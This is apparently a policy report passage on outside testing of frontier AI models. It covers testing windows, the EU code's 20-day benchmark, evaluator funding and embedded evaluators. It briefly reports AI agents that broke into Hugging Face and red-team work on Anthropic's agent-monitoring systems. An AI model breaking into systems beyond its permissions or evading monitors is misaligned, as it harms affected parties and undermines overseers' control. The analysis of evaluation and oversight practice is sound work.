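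The table compares the code and the playbook with the eight facts that a full statement of testing conditions would contain.

| Fact | European Commission's chapter, in the report to the AI Office | OpenAI's playbook, in evaluators' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested | Yes, with the reasons for choosing them | Not listed |
| First and last day | Not listed | Not listed |
| Working time and staff | Probably, as "other resources" | Only the model's running time |
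| Checkpoint, and difference from release | Partly: versions on the market, and scores across versions | Partly: the model tested |
| Interface and limits | Yes | Yes: tools, scaffold, safeguards, reasoning setting |
| What the developer told testers | Probably, as "other resources" | Partly: advice on elicitation |
| Who could review or block findings | Not listed | Not listed |
| What testers left undone | Only if the evaluator's attached report includes it | Partly: whether scores were still rising |

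Neither text requires the dates, which are the easiest of the eight facts to supply and the hardest to make look better than they are. A company could comply fully with both texts and still leave readers unable to work out how many days an evaluator had with the released model.

STREAM has the narrower purpose of standardizing reports on tests of chemical and biological risk. Companies and evaluators can use it to structure their reports, and outsiders can use it to judge those reports. Its developers think it would extend fairly easily to tests of cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Such a standard can help readers learn a good deal about a test, but it can't by itself give the testers more time.

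The AI Assurance Levels, a scale for audits of AI companies that researchers proposed in January 2026, are based partly on time. The lowest level, AAL-1, is an audit of limited duration. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous checking designed to hold up against deception, so testing done only before a launch would not qualify as AAL-4, however long it lasted. The levels have no legal force.

Governments have so far offered more advice than rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, published a document on best practice in July. Its ten members include the United States, Britain and the EU. The network now concentrates on the science of evaluation and works by building shared approaches, so companies do not have to follow its advice.

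Two of the members have written about the problems evaluators face when short of time. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as open as they can by default, especially about what a test is for and whose use of the model it represents, except about details that would help an attacker or spoil the test for later models. The UK AI Security Institute summarizes advice from its French counterpart, INESIA, that evaluators short of time, computing power, access or expertise should first work out which results would matter to a decision. This advice would be useful to an evaluator with three days, but it takes the short testing time as given.

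### Published windows against the 20 days

Fourteen of the testing times collected earlier are for models released after the code came out. Ten can be counted in weekdays, two have no figure, and two are given in hours of work, which can't be compared with a number of days.

Only one of the ten, METR's work on GPT-5, reaches 20 weekdays, and only by the longest way of counting. The other nine range from 3 to 12 weekdays on a generous count. The median of all ten is about six, less than a third of the benchmark.

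The nine short testing windows do not necessarily mean that companies breached the code nine times. The code requires qualified outside evaluators for each risk but doesn't require every evaluator to have the full period, so another evaluator whose dates were not published may have had longer. Preparation before access also counts. A company could reasonably argue that METR's standard task suite needs fewer days than a new kind of test. Some of the models may also have been exempt for some risks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most likely example because Anthropic did not consider it notably more capable than its predecessors, although the company's own threshold differs from the code's benchmark test.

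This explanation fits GPT-6 Astra less well. OpenAI calls it the most capable model it has broadly deployed, so its scores on general ability are very unlikely to match those of an earlier OpenAI model, as the exemption requires. Apollo had three days with it, and UK AISI ran out of time. Either another qualified evaluator had longer to study the same risks, or OpenAI has an argument that a few days were adequate, or the testing fell short of the code's standard. The system card doesn't show which is true, though the AI Office may be able to tell.

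By this count, the testing period the drafters consider ordinary is several times longer than what companies have usually reported. That could mean the companies are rushing, or that 20 days is more than a well-prepared evaluator needs. The evidence on elicitation and unfinished work favours the first explanation, at least for models that go well beyond their predecessors.

### Whether to fix a minimum

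The best argument for a firm minimum testing time is that nobody has to negotiate it. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill are badly placed to ask for another week, and the company's safety team is not much better placed once the launch date is set. A company that gives testers four weeks while its competitors give them four days is at a competitive disadvantage, which largely disappears if the same rule covers them all. Outsiders can also check whether a company met a numerical minimum, which they can't do if the standard is only "adequate" time.

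Requiring a minimum testing period for the finished model could delay its release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ten weeks apart, so holding the finished Opus 4.6 for four weeks of testing would have used 40% of that time. Research on the next model could have continued, but customers would have waited longer. A rule like the European one causes much less delay, because preparation and early checkpoints count towards the period. But it gives less assurance about the released model, unless the company reserves a few days at the end to retest it.

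Cost is a harder problem, because there are few evaluators. If one organisation tested for four developers that each released six models a year, spending 20 business days on each model would take 480 days. A year has only about 250 business days, so the organisation would need two full teams working without a break. According to Tech Policy Press, philanthropy has helped to pay for independent assessments so far, but the money is unpredictable and too little to support the field as it grows. The article proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. Pooled funding would also make evaluators less financially dependent on the companies whose models they test.

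Industry lobbyists raised a related complaint about a draft of the code. They argued that requiring sufficient time, engineering support and computing budgets for outside evaluators went far beyond norms that were still taking shape. Judging by the count above, they described the norms fairly, but that may not be a reason to reject the rule, since one purpose of a code is to change practice.

A minimum in calendar days can also reward access that nobody can use. The illustrative test suite from the discussion of short windows needs 6.84 billion tokens. Twenty business days, from a Monday to a Friday, span 26 calendar days, or 37,440 minutes:

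6.84 billion tokens ÷ 37,440 minutes ≈ 183,000 tokens a minute

If the interface is too slow, an evaluator cannot finish a single run in 20 business days. At 100,000 tokens a minute, the run would take 47.5 days, yet the developer could still truthfully report 20 business days of access. The European drafters dealt with this by listing time alongside engineers to fix what breaks and computing budgets large enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. A legislator who copied only the number of days would invite this kind of compliance.

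A less obvious risk is that 20 days becomes the usual testing time rather than the minimum. Studies that compare people working with and without a model take several weeks on their own, and a new kind of risk may need a test that nobody has built yet. The words "at least" and the reference to a method's novelty allow for longer testing, but a busy company is likely to default to 20 days.

Despite these objections, a minimum testing time is justified for models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors, as long as evaluators also get enough throughput and the testing dates are published. The case is much weaker for small updates, and the European exemption seems about right in principle. But the company decides whether the exemption applies and explains its decision only to the AI Office.

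### Evaluators who stay

These standards assume that testing should prepare for a model's release. Hobbhahn objects that a capable model could do harm earlier, during training or internal use, and this objection applies equally to a four-week and a four-day testing window. METR's study of the AI agents that four companies were using internally in early 2026 moved away from testing one release at a time, but it still covered a limited period.

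*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access to a company's systems, staff and documents comparable to that of the employees who assess the same risks, usually while working in its offices. Bank examiners and inspectors of nuclear plants and food factories already work on site. The paper considers assessments held when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced. It recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a targeted investigation after any serious incident. Evaluators can then check whether a fix still works months later, which they cannot do with pre-launch tests alone.

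The first trials were short. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that both exercises were narrow. The exercises also suggest that working on site doesn't make up for too little time or access.

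In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman then did the same for OpenAI. The AI Evaluator Forum endorsed the idea and set out minimum conditions for it to be credible. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations, and Anthropic has published the most detail about terms.

According to Reuters, the six METR employees at Anthropic can use internal systems roughly as its risk assessment teams can, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practice. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them in public without revealing what they cover. These terms are much better than those METR accepted for its model evaluations, which required approval by OpenAI's lawyers and communications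 staff. They were hard to get. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. In the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. In the middle tier, an evaluator gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and may move up afterwards. Because "embedded evaluator" can refer to different levels of access, a report should name the tier.

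If all six people in the building work full-time, they could put in about 390 days of work between two quarterly reports, since a quarter has about 65 business days. The single employee in March put in 15. But readers can't tell from a six-month presence how long anyone examined a particular model. A company could truthfully advertise permanent outside scrutiny of a release that its evaluators barely examined because they were busy with an incident. The quarterly reports would need to give the working days spent on each subject. METR has also asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions, all of which would help readers judge the rest of the reports.

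Embedded evaluators also don't replace specialists who test a finished model with a list of attacks. Charnock and colleagues focus on risks from a company's internal use of AI: how well it monitors its agents, what the agents are permitted to do and whether its models behave as intended. The weeks before release still matter a great deal for a separate question, whether the public version helps a novice make a pathogen.

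Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, with its AI business Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The European code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Accenture might meet that definition because it is so large, but it has an obvious interest in keeping a partner happy.

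Outside testing before release depends entirely on the companies' consent. Several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord in late September that commits them to using independent outside auditors, but the accord is also voluntary. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.
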